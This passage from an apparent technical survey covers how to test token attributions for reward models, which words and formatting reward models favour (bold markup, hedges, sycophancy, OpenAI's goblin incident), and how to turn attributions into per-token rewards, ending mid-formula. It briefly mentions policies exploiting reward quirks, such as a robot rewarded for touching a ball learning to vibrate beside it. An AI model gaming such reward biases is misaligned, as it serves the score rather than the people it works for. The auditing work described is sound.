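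The difficulty is probably worse for a reward model, because any thirty scattered words from a 300-word answer make a terrible response. Sufficiency is therefore most useful for whole sentences, and even then only as a comparison with random sentences from the same response.

### Rewrite the response instead of damaging it

One can avoid broken text by using a language model to rewrite the response without the feature being tested. For instance, to test whether a reward model scores responses higher for a cheerful tone, one could rewrite each cheerful response in a gloomy tone and compare the scores. But the language model may also correct typos, tidy the formatting or change the length, and the difference in scores then includes the effects of those changes.

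Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. They change the feature, change it back, and compare the two rewrites with each other, leaving the original out of the comparison. Let $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ be a rewrite of $y$ without the feature and $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ a rewrite with it. For a response that has the feature, the estimated effect is

$$\delta = r\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x, \text{Re}(y,0)\big).$$

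If a response lacks the feature, the method first adds it and then removes it. Averaging over many responses gives the feature's average effect on the score.

Suppose a cheerful response with typos scores 1.0. Rewriting it to be gloomy also corrects the typos, and the new version scores 0.9. Rewriting that version to be cheerful again raises the score to 1.6. Both rewrites are free of typos, so comparing them shows that cheerfulness adds 0.7. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that cheerfulness adds only 0.1, because correcting the typos raised the score by 0.6.

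Reber and colleagues prove that the average is unbiased under two assumptions. The stray changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, and their effect on the reward must add to the effect of the feature. If the rewriting model writes longer answers whenever it makes the tone cheerful, the first assumption fails and part of the effect of length remains in the estimate. Reber and colleagues say the theorem shows only that the approach can work.

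RATE measures the effect of features such as sentiment or helpfulness rather than tokens, but it can still test a pattern in token attributions. Suppose the points attributed to flattering phrases average 0.8 per response. If one rewrite removes the flattery and a second restores it, the scores of the two rewrites should differ by roughly 0.8 on average. A difference near zero would be a good reason to doubt the attributions. Agreement would support them only on average, because the rewrites change many words at once and the stray changes may not cancel out in an individual response.

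### Compare the estimates with exact replacement

Computing the exact effects of the tokens that a gradient estimate ranks highest removes the estimate's false positives. Doing the same for random tokens from the rest of the response, for example 40 in addition to the top 20, tests the estimate as a whole, because the sample can include important tokens that the estimate missed due to saturation.

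A simple summary is the mean squared error over the $m$ tokens in the sample,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (a_i - d_i)^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the estimate and $d_i$ the exact effect. This is a version of infidelity, one of the measures that Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. If the estimates for two tokens are 0.8 and 0.1 and the exact effects are 0.6 and 1.5, the error is 1.0, nearly all of it from the token that the gradient missed.

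Squared errors depend on the scale of the scores, so it helps to report a correlation as well. Faithfulness correlation, another measure in the same comparison, replaces random groups of tokens and correlates the drops in score with the sums of the groups' attributions. It can reveal interactions that replacing single tokens would miss.

The single-token comparison is fair only to methods meant to estimate the effect of replacing one token. A Shapley value can differ from the exact deletion score without being wrong.

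A linear calculation can be a poor predictor of an intervention's result, as Nadaf found in component-swapping experiments with the reward-lens software library. The experiments tested attention and feed-forward blocks, not tokens. The average rank correlation between the size of a block's term in the score and the size of the effect of swapping its activity was −0.256 for the reward model Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

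These averages are based on only three preference pairs per model, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. The library's evaluation as a whole used about 695 pairs per model. The comparison with interventions may have used fewer partly because swapping all 64 blocks took about 30 minutes per pair. The individual correlations ranged from −0.445 to 0.125. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward block had the largest term, 5.60 points, but swapping its activity had almost no effect. Swapping the activity of the first feed-forward block changed the score by 30.31 points.

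Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, arguing that parallel paths make up for a change in a late block, whereas everything downstream depends on the early blocks. This is plausible in general, but it can't explain the result for the last block, because only a normalisation step and the output weights come after it. The way the swaps worked may also have contributed to the mismatch. The experiment is a good argument for checking estimates against interventions, but it doesn't measure how accurate token gradients are.

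### Change the reference input

The next test is to recompute the attribution with a different reference input and count how many of the top 20 tokens change sign. If many do, any finding about those tokens should state which reference input was used. Stable signs are weaker evidence than changed signs, because two reference inputs that are equally unlike the reward model's training data can produce the same misleading attribution.

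Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show why the reference can cause problems. For example, two models might each take one input $t$, with a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first is $f(t) = t$. The second, $g$, rises from 0 to 1.5 as $t$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 at $t = 1$. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is 1 for both models. But a small increase in $t$ from 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$, a difference that the plain gradient shows and the attribution doesn't.

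Their main theorem extends this to models with many inputs and to every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients both qualify. Suppose someone uses an input's attribution to decide between two descriptions of how the output responds to that input near its current value, such as "rises" and "falls". Whatever decision rule they use,

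$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1,$$

where specificity is the guaranteed chance of being right when one description is true and sensitivity the guaranteed chance when the other is. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary around its current value, with the reference partly or wholly outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. Embeddings can vary continuously, so the theorem seems to apply to integrated gradients on a reward model. It does not cover Shapley values that treat a token only as present or absent, because Bilodeau and colleagues extend the argument only to discrete inputs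 with more than a few values.

The result is also a worst-case one. It rules out a guarantee that covers every model in the class, but attributions may be much more reliable for a particular trained reward model. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, training networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but none of text. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising an input would raise the output, and which inputs the output was sensitive to. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. Changing the reference input for integrated gradients affected the results, but nothing known in advance would have identified the better choice.

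Even where the theorem doesn't apply, a token with a share of zero can still affect the score. Suppose a response contains two key words. It scores 0 with neither, −1 with only the first, 0 with only the second and 1 with both. The Shapley value of the first word is 0, because it lowers the score by 1 on its own and raises it by 1 when the other word is present. Yet deleting it from the finished response lowers the score by 1.

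Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then querying the model. For continuous inputs this can take many evaluations, such as the roughly 20,000 in their example of detecting whether a model is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark. Many questions about a response take far fewer. To find out whether the score would change without the second sentence, one can delete that sentence and score the response again.

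### Plant a cue in the training data

None of the tests so far has a known right answer. Training a reward model to respond to a particular phrase provides one, because we can then check whether the attribution identifies that phrase. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* uses this design for text classifiers, and it is straightforward to adapt to reward models.

The test starts with a harmless phrase that can be added or removed without breaking the grammar, such as the opening "Good question." The tester adds it to one response in some of the training pairs, always labels that response as the preferred one, and trains a copy of the reward model on the result. The tester then adds the phrase to new responses and measures how much the score rises. This measurement is essential because it shows whether the model learned the cue, which it must do before an attribution can reveal it, and how large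 the effect is. If the phrase raises the score by 2 points on average, its tokens should together receive about 2 points, at least when the phrase doesn't interact with the rest of the response.

The next step is to compute attributions for responses that contain the phrase and count how often its tokens rank at the top. With a three-token phrase in a 300-token response, a random ranking puts any given token of the phrase in the top three 1% of the time, so even a moderate success rate is clear evidence that the method does better than chance. A reward model trained on the same pairs without the phrase serves as a control. If the method also highlights "Good question." for the control model, it may be responding to the phrase's position or rarity and not to anything the model learned.

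Harder cues test particular weaknesses. A phrase that lowers the score shows whether a method gets the sign right, which attention-based credit can't do for a single token. A phrase that affects the score only when the response also contains a number tests how a method handles interactions. Two interchangeable phrases that earn a single bonus, even when both appear, test how it handles redundancy.

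Failing this test is more informative than passing it. A method that misses a cue with a known, strong effect is unlikely to find subtle ones. A method that passes may still miss a diffuse preference, such as one for confident writing, because a fixed phrase that always makes a response win is probably much easier to find. The test also runs on a specially trained copy, so the result may not hold for the reward model being audited.

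### When the tests disagree

An attribution can do well on one test and badly on another even if both tests work perfectly. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a small constructed model of four features. The full input scores 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points respectively. They compare three attributions, taking the two highest-ranked features of each as its top features:

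| Attribution of features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each of the three attributions does best on one measure, but the one that exactly matches the effect of removing each feature alone does worst on the other two. This happens because features 3 and 4 interact. Removing feature 3 alone lowers the score by only 2 points and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19, because each can largely substitute for the other. The example proves that such reversals are possible, but doesn't show how often they occur with real models.

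Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an attribution to be "faithful" is incomplete without specifying what the attribution should mean, and that this should depend on its use. Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. But if the lender's record of credit use is wrong, correcting it would lower the risk score by 4, and the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

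The same choice arises with reward models. If the question is how a single edit would change the score, the attributions should match exact replacement. Comprehensiveness, measured on the margin, tests whether a few stock phrases account for a response's lead over its rival. It is best to choose the test before computing any attributions, because almost any method can score best on one of several tests.

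## Which words and phrases reward models react to

When a response is a single token, the whole score belongs to that token. A vocabulary is also small enough to score every possible one-token response, and *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) does this for ten openly available reward models. The evidence is patchier for phrases inside longer responses, and most of it comes from experiments that change a phrase and score the response again.

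### Scoring every one-word answer

The ten models come from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a benchmark that tests how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. They have between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and four are built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama, including word fragments, emoji and scraps of program code. Because every token was scored, not just a sample, the ranking is exact for that question.

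Here are some of the extremes for two models that one developer trained on the same preference data, leaving out variants in spelling:

| | Gemma-based, 2 billion parameters | Llama-based, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | "LOVE" 4.56, "felicity" 4.47, "sonder" 4.22, "Wonder" 4.19 | "freedom" 3.36, "LOVE" 3.25, "LIFE" 3.20, "CONNECTION" 2.97 |
| Among the lowest | "rape" −9.63, "Hitler" −9.56, "murderers" −9.50 | ".assertFalse" −11.43, "homosexuals" −11.31, "jihadists" −11.06 |

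The Gemma-based model gives its lowest scores mostly to violence, slurs and profanity, which Christian and colleagues suggest reflects training for harmlessness. The Llama-based model gives its lowest scores mostly to code, which they suggest reflects training for helpfulness. But both models learned from the same preference data, so the data alone can't explain the difference.

Raw scores can't be compared across the ten models, because the average token scored −30.4 under one and 16.6 under another. Rankings can be compared, but they agree only moderately. On a list of 7,530 people, things and concepts from Wikipedia, the average rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between two models was 0.55. "Unconditional love" ranked first under five models, "Sports bra" under one and "Gödel, Escher, Bach" under another. A finding about the words one reward model scores highest therefore needs checking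 before anyone applies it to another model.

### How the question's wording and a word's frequency matter

The token rankings hardly changed when the question asked for the "best" thing instead of the "greatest". Asking for the "worst" thing didn't simply reverse them, since many tokens scored badly under both the positive and negative questions, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well under both.

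Christian and colleagues also compared the scores with published ratings of how positive or negative each word is. For positive questions, scores rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models for "greatest" and nine for "best". For "worst", scores were on average more sensitive to differences among negative words, but only five of the ten models showed this. The researchers compare the pattern to framing effects in people, who attend more to good features when choosing an option and to bad ones when rejecting it. They also suggest that asking annotators which response is better, never which is worse, may leave reward models poor at telling bad responses apart. They didn't test this by training a reward model on judgments of which response is worse.

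More common words tended to score higher. Since positive words are also more common in English, Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis while accounting for sentiment. The table gives the number of models, out of ten, with a statistically significant frequency effect:

| Question | Frequency alone | Accounting for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
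| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

The paper concludes that reward models overvalue frequent words, perhaps because the base model's knowledge of which words are likely affects the score. By this count, the evidence is good for the "worst" question and weak for the "best" question. The second analysis presumably covers only words with a sentiment rating, so some effects may have lost significance because it included fewer words.

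### Names of groups of people

Several models gave very low scores to words for groups of people. In the Llama-based model above, "homosexuals" ranked second to last out of roughly 128,000 tokens, and "blacks" ranked near the bottom in the Gemma-based one. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because such words appear disproportionately in unsafe responses that annotators rejected, so the reward model learned to penalise the words themselves. Researchers have found the same fault in hate-speech classifiers.

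One-word answers are hard to interpret as evidence for this. "Homosexuals" is an odd reply to a question about the greatest thing ever, regardless of one's view of the group, and it ought to score badly as a reply to the question about the worst. It is fairer to compare it with the names of other groups. When the researchers added each token's "best" and "worst" scores, "Jews" had the lowest total in the Gemma-based model, but "Germans" and "Whites" were also among the lowest twenty. Another model's lowest-scoring answers to the "greatest" question include both "Democrats" and "Republicans". Part of the penalty therefore seems to apply to naming any group, although words for minorities appear more often in these lists.

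The comparison with human rankings is more worrying. Christian and colleagues collected 1.8 million choices from EloEverything, a website where visitors pick which of two Wikipedia items they rank higher. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th of the 7,530 items, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The visitors aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures with the items. Large gaps also occur for harmless items such as "Electronics", which visitors ranked 78th and the models ranked about 4,000th. Even so, the choice of sample alone can't easily explain a gap of 6,400 places.

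### What comes from the base model

A word's score may reflect the language model underlying the reward model more than it reflects the annotators. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, extended the three questions to 54 variants, half positive and half negative. It compared words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", with words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Llama-based reward models ranked the achievement words higher and the relationship words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed for negative questions. The difference was medium-sized (Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43), and the base models' word probabilities showed the same split before any reward training.

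The team then trained its own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same data and settings. The gap between them was widest at the start and narrowed until about a third of the way through training. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. So an auditor who finds that a reward model favours "freedom" can't assume that the annotators favoured it.

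### From one word to a whole response

A one-word score measures a word's effect when no other words are present. In a full response, the same word can have the opposite effect, as "bad" does in "not bad". One-word scores are therefore good for comparing reward models and finding words to investigate, but not for measuring how many points "love" adds to a 300-word answer. Some of the lowest scores are also extrapolations, because preference data probably contains few one-word answers and almost certainly none that consist of ".assertFalse".

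In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues also tested multi-token strings, using a search method from jailbreak research. The method starts with a string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using gradients to choose swaps that should raise or lower the score. They ran it on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model and found patterns similar to those for single tokens. Strings of code scored lowest, and answers stressing that the matter is subjective scored well when the question no longer asked for one word. However, many of the best strings were ungrammatical and unlike anything a policy would normally write. These results are some evidence that the one-word results aren't peculiar to single tokens, but the researchers didn't formally test the framing effect on longer responses.

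### Formatting marks

In that search, "LOVE" scored 4.56 as the greatest thing ever, while "\*\* LOVE \*\*" scored 9.05. The double asterisks, which mark bold type in Markdown, the notation chatbots use for formatting, appear to have added about 4.5 points. Because the search looked for extreme strings, the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary responses.

*SteerRM* (2026) describes a way to measure it there. For each prompt, one writes the same content once in Markdown and once as plain text, and computes

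$$\Delta(x) = r(x, y^{\text{md}}) - r(x, y^{\text{pl}}).$$

If two versions of a response have the same content, any consistent gap between their scores comes from the formatting. To find which kind of formatting is responsible, an auditor can make versions that differ only in bold type, only in headings or only in bullet points. Correlating scores with counts of features is quicker but gives weaker evidence. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures paragraphing by the number of line breaks and length by the number of characters. A correlation between line breaks and scores could arise because better answers have more paragraphs.

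### Hedges and refusals

The clearest result for a single phrase concerns a hedge. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, with questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. They wrote each answer in two ways, beginning either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". For a reward model that is capable of the task, they argue, the scores should satisfy

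$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I),$$

where $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one and $U$ the hedge. A correct answer should beat an incorrect one whether or not it has the hedge, and a wrong answer should lose less if it admits doubt.

All five models significantly preferred wrong answers without the hedge to wrong answers with it. The hedge also made correct answers lose to wrong ones more often, and accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. This is good evidence because the content of the answer stayed the same and the effect appeared in every model. But the hedge adds seven words, so a neutral opening of the same length would have been a useful control. Fein and colleagues also estimated the direction in which the hedge moves the reward model's final vector. Removing that direction significantly reduced the bias, and it also worked on data unlike the examples used to estimate the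 direction.

Fein and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the high scores for "depends" in the one-word experiments, probably because the kinds of question differ. "Depends" is a sensible reply to a question about the greatest thing ever, which has no correct answer, but a hedge adds little to the answer to an arithmetic problem. Averaging the effect of hedging over all prompts could hide both reactions.

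The form of the hedge may matter too. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for the scores of 50 response pairs and filtered them with counterfactual tests. It lists six suspected biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, including higher scores for prestigious-sounding language and for uncertainty expressed in numbers. "I'm 80% confident" might therefore raise a score where "I'm not entirely sure" lowers it. This is a guess, because none of these studies compared the two phrases on the same reward model.

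There is less evidence on refusals and flattery. "Impossible", which Christian and colleagues read as a refusal to choose, scored well as an answer for both the best and the worst thing ever, but this is weak evidence of how reward models score a chatbot declining a dangerous request. Fein and colleagues found that reward models still reward sycophancy, and that removing a single direction doesn't fix it well. Sycophancy here means agreeing with the user, so the result doesn't show how an opening such as "Great question!" affects the score.

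### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a preference for particular words that affected ChatGPT. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored outputs containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI removed that reward and filtered the training data, though GPT-5.5 had already started training.

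Comparing outputs for the same task removes differences between prompts, but the outputs can still differ in other ways. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and playfulness is what the reward was meant to encourage. The comparison therefore shows which reward favoured these outputs, but not that the word itself raised their scores. The 76.2% figure also doesn't measure the size of the advantage.

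### Does the score depend on the prompt?

A reward model that neglects the prompt will misjudge phrases that suit one question and not another. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Lost in the Context*, using a reward model they built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on 161,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The prompt here includes all earlier turns of the conversation.

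Part of their evidence is attention weights, which can be a poor guide to what a score depends on. They divided the prompt into five equal segments and averaged the weights over groups of four layers. These are the ranges across the seven groups:

| Part of the input | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| Marker at the start and marker between prompt and response | 60–89% |
| Prompt, all five segments | 5–22% |
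| Response | 6–20% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that the reward model relies mostly on the response and gives the prompt too little attention. The attention weights support the point about special tokens better than the comparison between prompt and response, since the prompt as a whole got about as much attention as the response, or more, in every group of layers. The marker between prompt and response took 27–40% of the attention. Because it comes after the whole prompt, its vector can contain a summary of the prompt, so some of the attention that seems wasted on it may carry information about what the user asked.

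The researchers also report that the reward model attended more to the prompt when it judged a pair correctly, but their published data can't confirm this. The attention shares for ten prompt segments add up to about 1 for both correct and incorrect judgments, so they show where in the prompt the attention fell but not whether the prompt got more of it overall.

Removing text gives more direct evidence. Dou and colleagues cut the prompt from the beginning and measured how often the reward model still picked the preferred response:

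| Share of the prompt removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the reward model kept more than half of its advantage over guessing after the researchers removed 97% of the prompt. It may still rely heavily on the user's question, because their analysis found that the text that matters for judging a response tends to come near the end of the prompt, which they removed last. Some responses are also recognisably bad whatever the question was.

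The next test changed a key part of the prompt but kept the response the same. In one conversation, a user asks for tips on switching to a plant-based diet, and a response about meal preparation and balanced meals scores 3.06. Dou and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that the user asks how to reduce their environmental impact. The response no longer answers the question, but its score fell only to 2.91. In another conversation, a user who needs a laptop for office work gets a list of gaming laptops, which scores 1.52. Changing the last request from laptops "suitable for everyday office work" to "a few more laptops" raised the score to 2.36, although the user's earlier statement about office work was still there. The wording of the last request evidently affected the score, but the earlier turn seems to have had little effect.

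These two cases are hand-picked, and they compare scores across different prompts, whose zero points can differ. If the rewritten prompt raised all scores by 2 points, an observed fall of 0.15 would mean a real penalty of 2.15. Scoring a second, suitable response under both prompts would have shown whether the zero point had shifted.

Another experiment avoids the problem because it compares two responses under the same prompt, so differences in the zero point don't matter. It uses a dataset called RPR, in which the same question appears in two scenarios and the better of two responses depends on the scenario. The reward model failed to change its preference in 81% of the samples. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the reward model neglects relevant parts of the prompt. However, the experiment covers a single model that was only moderately accurate even on data like its training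 set, and newer reward models may do better.

### Credit for the closing token

Special tokens also receive a lot of credit in attributions that don't rely on attention. Koo and colleagues coloured the tokens of a sample response by their share of the reward under several combinations of Shapley values, LIME and attention weights. Almost all combinations gave a high share to the token that ends the response. The researchers suspect the reward model learned to produce its score at that token, so it necessarily receives credit.

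This explanation is plausible. If a method masks the closing token, the reward model has to compute its score at a position where it never learned to produce one, and the score may change a lot. The closing token's share then measures how much the reward model depends on its usual format. It doesn't measure anything about the writing, since every complete response ends with the same token. An auditor can leave the closing token in place in every altered copy and divide the score among only the other tokens. The observation comes from one response that Koo and colleagues chose as representative, so it's worth checking the closing token's share on other responses before changing the method.

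### Confirming a finding by editing the phrase

Suppose an attribution gives high shares to the opening "Great question!" and an auditor wants to know whether the phrase really earns points. Fein and colleagues' experiment with the hedge is a good model. The auditor collects several hundred responses to varied prompts and makes two copies of each, one that begins with the phrase $p$ and one that begins with a neutral opening $q$ of similar length, such as "Here's my answer." The estimated effect is

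$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i,\, p + y_i) - r(x_i,\, q + y_i)\big].$$

If "Great question!" raises the score by an average of 0.9 over 400 responses and a neutral opening raises it by 0.3, the effect of the flattery is 0.6. If the individual differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is $1.5/\sqrt{400} = 0.075$, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an advantage of 0.6 raises the flattering response's probability of being preferred from 50% to 65%.

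Adding a phrase to responses that lacked it can produce slightly unnatural text, so the auditor should also delete the phrase from responses in which a policy wrote it. If adding the phrase raises the score by 0.6 and deleting it lowers the score by about as much, the effect probably doesn't come from clumsy editing. Reporting the results separately for correct and incorrect answers, and for factual questions and matters of opinion, also helps, because a hedge may gain points in one group and lose them in another. The most serious errors occur when adding the phrase makes a wrong answer score higher than a correct one.

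These edits measure the phrase's effect on the reward model's score, which the auditor can compare with the average share that the attribution gave the phrase. If the attribution gives "Great question!" 2 points and the edits give 0.6, the attribution is a misleading estimate of what removing the phrase would do. A planted cue can test whether the attribution method finds such phrases. Qualities that run through a whole response, such as a flattering tone, have no single phrase to delete, so RATE's double rewrites are more suitable for them.

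The choice of replacement determines what the test measures. Replacing "a little goblin in the code" with "a little glitch in the code", and leaving the rest of the response unchanged, tests whether the word "goblin" itself raises the score. If the score hardly changes, the reward probably favours the playful style around the word, and penalising the word alone might only make the policy switch to another creature. OpenAI also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in its training data.

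## Turning attributions into per-token rewards

Training a policy with token attributions requires converting them into rewards at particular tokens. Several papers prove that their conversion leaves the best policy unchanged. These proofs concern each response's total reward, but training usually credits a token only with the sum of rewards from that token onward, which can favour different tokens than the total does.

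### From attributions to weights

Suppose a three-token response scores 2 and its attributions are 2, 1 and −1. The simplest conversion pays these numbers as they are, as Cao and colleagues do with their Shapley values. Other methods turn the attributions into positive weights that sum to 1 and multiply the weights by the score. Zhang and colleagues use a softmax with temperature $\tau$, and P2T, the gradient method from *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, uses magnitudes:

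$$w_i = \frac{\exp(a_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j/\tau)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad w_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|}.$$

| Conversion | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions as they are | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Softmax ($\tau = 1$) times the score | 1.41 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Magnitude times the score | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The third token lowered the score, but both kinds of weights give it a positive reward. When the weights are magnitudes, it gets the same reward as the second token, which raised the score.

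Softmax weights depend on the scale of the attributions and the length of the response. If one token in a 500-token response has an attribution of 1 and the rest have 0, a softmax with $\tau = 1$ gives that token 0.5% of the score. The temperature would have to be about 0.16 to give it half. Magnitude weights give it the whole score, but they also amplify noise. In a two-token response, attributions of 0.001 and 0.003 become weights of 25% and 75%, even if the difference is only noise. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) adds a small constant to every token's value before normalising. With a constant of 0.1, the same two tokens get 49.5% and 50.5%.

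ARCA's weights come from changes in the policy's hidden states, not from a reward model, but its measure of concentration, the effective-token ratio, works for any weights. For $T$ tokens, the ratio is $1/(T\sum_t w_t^2)$, which is 1 when the weights are equal and $1/T$ when one token has all the weight. In the table, it is 0.59 for the softmax and 0.89 for magnitudes. Logging the ratio during training would show whether the attribution has become a uniform split.

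P2T doesn't pay only the weighted shares. Every token in a reasoning step gets the whole step score $R_s$ plus a bonus:

$$r_i = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s,$$

with $\eta = 0.5$ by default. The paper keeps the first term to limit the damage from noisy attributions. In a 200-token step that scores 1, a token with average influence gets 1.0025, and one with 20% of the influence gets 1.1. Most of each reward therefore comes from the process reward model's step score, and the attribution changes it only a little.

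The paper also reports results for a signed version, which replaces the bonus with $\eta\,\text{sign}(a_i)\,w_i |R_s|$. Suppose a step scores −1 and a token with 20% of the influence pushed the score up. The signed version gives that token −0.9, a smaller penalty than its neighbours get, while the default gives it −1.1, a larger one. Training with the signed version gave worse results, even though it seems more sensible in this example. The paper suggests this is because positive and negative terms don't balance within a step.

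### How the zero point changes the rewards

As with attention-based credit, multiplying any positive weights by the raw score makes the rewards depend on the scale's arbitrary zero point. Suppose a response scores 2 and its two tokens have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so their rewards are 1.4 and 0.6. Subtracting 3 from every score changes this response's score to −1 and the rewards to −0.7 and −0.3, so the token that had the larger reward now has the larger penalty.

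A softmax over signed attributions can make this worse. Koo and colleagues apply one to Shapley values and LIME coefficients before multiplying by the score. If a response scores −2 and its two tokens have attributions of 1 and −3, the first token gets 98% of the weight. The token that raised the score then gets a reward of −1.96, while the token that lowered it gets −0.04.

P2T has a similar weakness, because it works only if the process reward model gives correct steps positive scores and erroneous steps negative ones.

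The remedy is to apply the weights to a quantity that doesn't change when all scores shift by the same amount, such as the difference from a reference input's score or the GRPO advantage. ARCA multiplies its weights by the advantage. Hu and colleagues also reweight the advantage, keeping its sign and its mean over the response.

### Keeping part of the score for the end

Most methods that multiply weights by a score can also keep part of the score as a final reward. With $R$ as the response-level score and $T$ as the last token, the mixture is

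$$r_t = \beta\, w_t R + (1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}[t=T]\,R.$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is the usual sparse reward, and at $\beta = 1$ the whole score is distributed across the tokens according to the attribution. Chan and colleagues use this formula with attention weights. Cao and colleagues use the same mixture with Shapley values in place of $w_t R$, setting the coefficient to 0.8 for film reviews and instruction following and to 1.0 for summaries. Koo and colleagues also start from 0.8, then use Bayesian optimisation to choose the mixture. They run 25 short training trials on 80 samples each and keep the coefficients that give the highest reward on validation prompts.

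Chan and colleagues' first formula adds the attention-based rewards to the full final reward, so the total is $2R$. Doubling the score doesn't change which policy is best if the score is the only reward. But training usually also penalizes drifting from the starting model, and doubling the score halves that penalty's relative strength. The mixture avoids this because its total stays at $R$.

### When to pay, and what each token is credited with

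A phrase's attribution can be given as a reward at one token or spread over several. Cao and colleagues assign a phrase's Shapley value to its last token. *PAMT* (2026), a machine translation method, spreads the gain from each step evenly over the step's tokens.

The difference matters because many algorithms credit each token with its return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that token to the end:

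$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k.$$

Suppose a four-token phrase has a share of 2 and the rest of the response has a share of 1. If the phrase's reward arrives at its last token, all four tokens have a return-to-go of 3. Spreading the reward evenly gives them 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5, so later tokens in the phrase get less credit only because of their position.

A return-to-go also needs a suitable baseline. Zhang and colleagues subtract one mean and divide by one standard deviation, both taken over all positions of all responses in the group. Suppose every response in a group has four tokens, equal weights and a score of 1. The returns-to-go are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Ordinary GRPO would make no update, because all the responses scored the same. These advantages depend only on position, so their effect averages out over many samples, but it adds noise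 to each batch. PPO's value function can remove the effect of position, because it predicts a separate return-to-go for each prefix.

P2T doesn't compute a return-to-go. It adds the token's reward directly to the GRPO advantage, which has different consequences.

### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards can easily lead a policy astray. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recount how a football-playing robot with a reward for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when such additions are safe. Let a potential $\Phi$ assign any number to each state, and add

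$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

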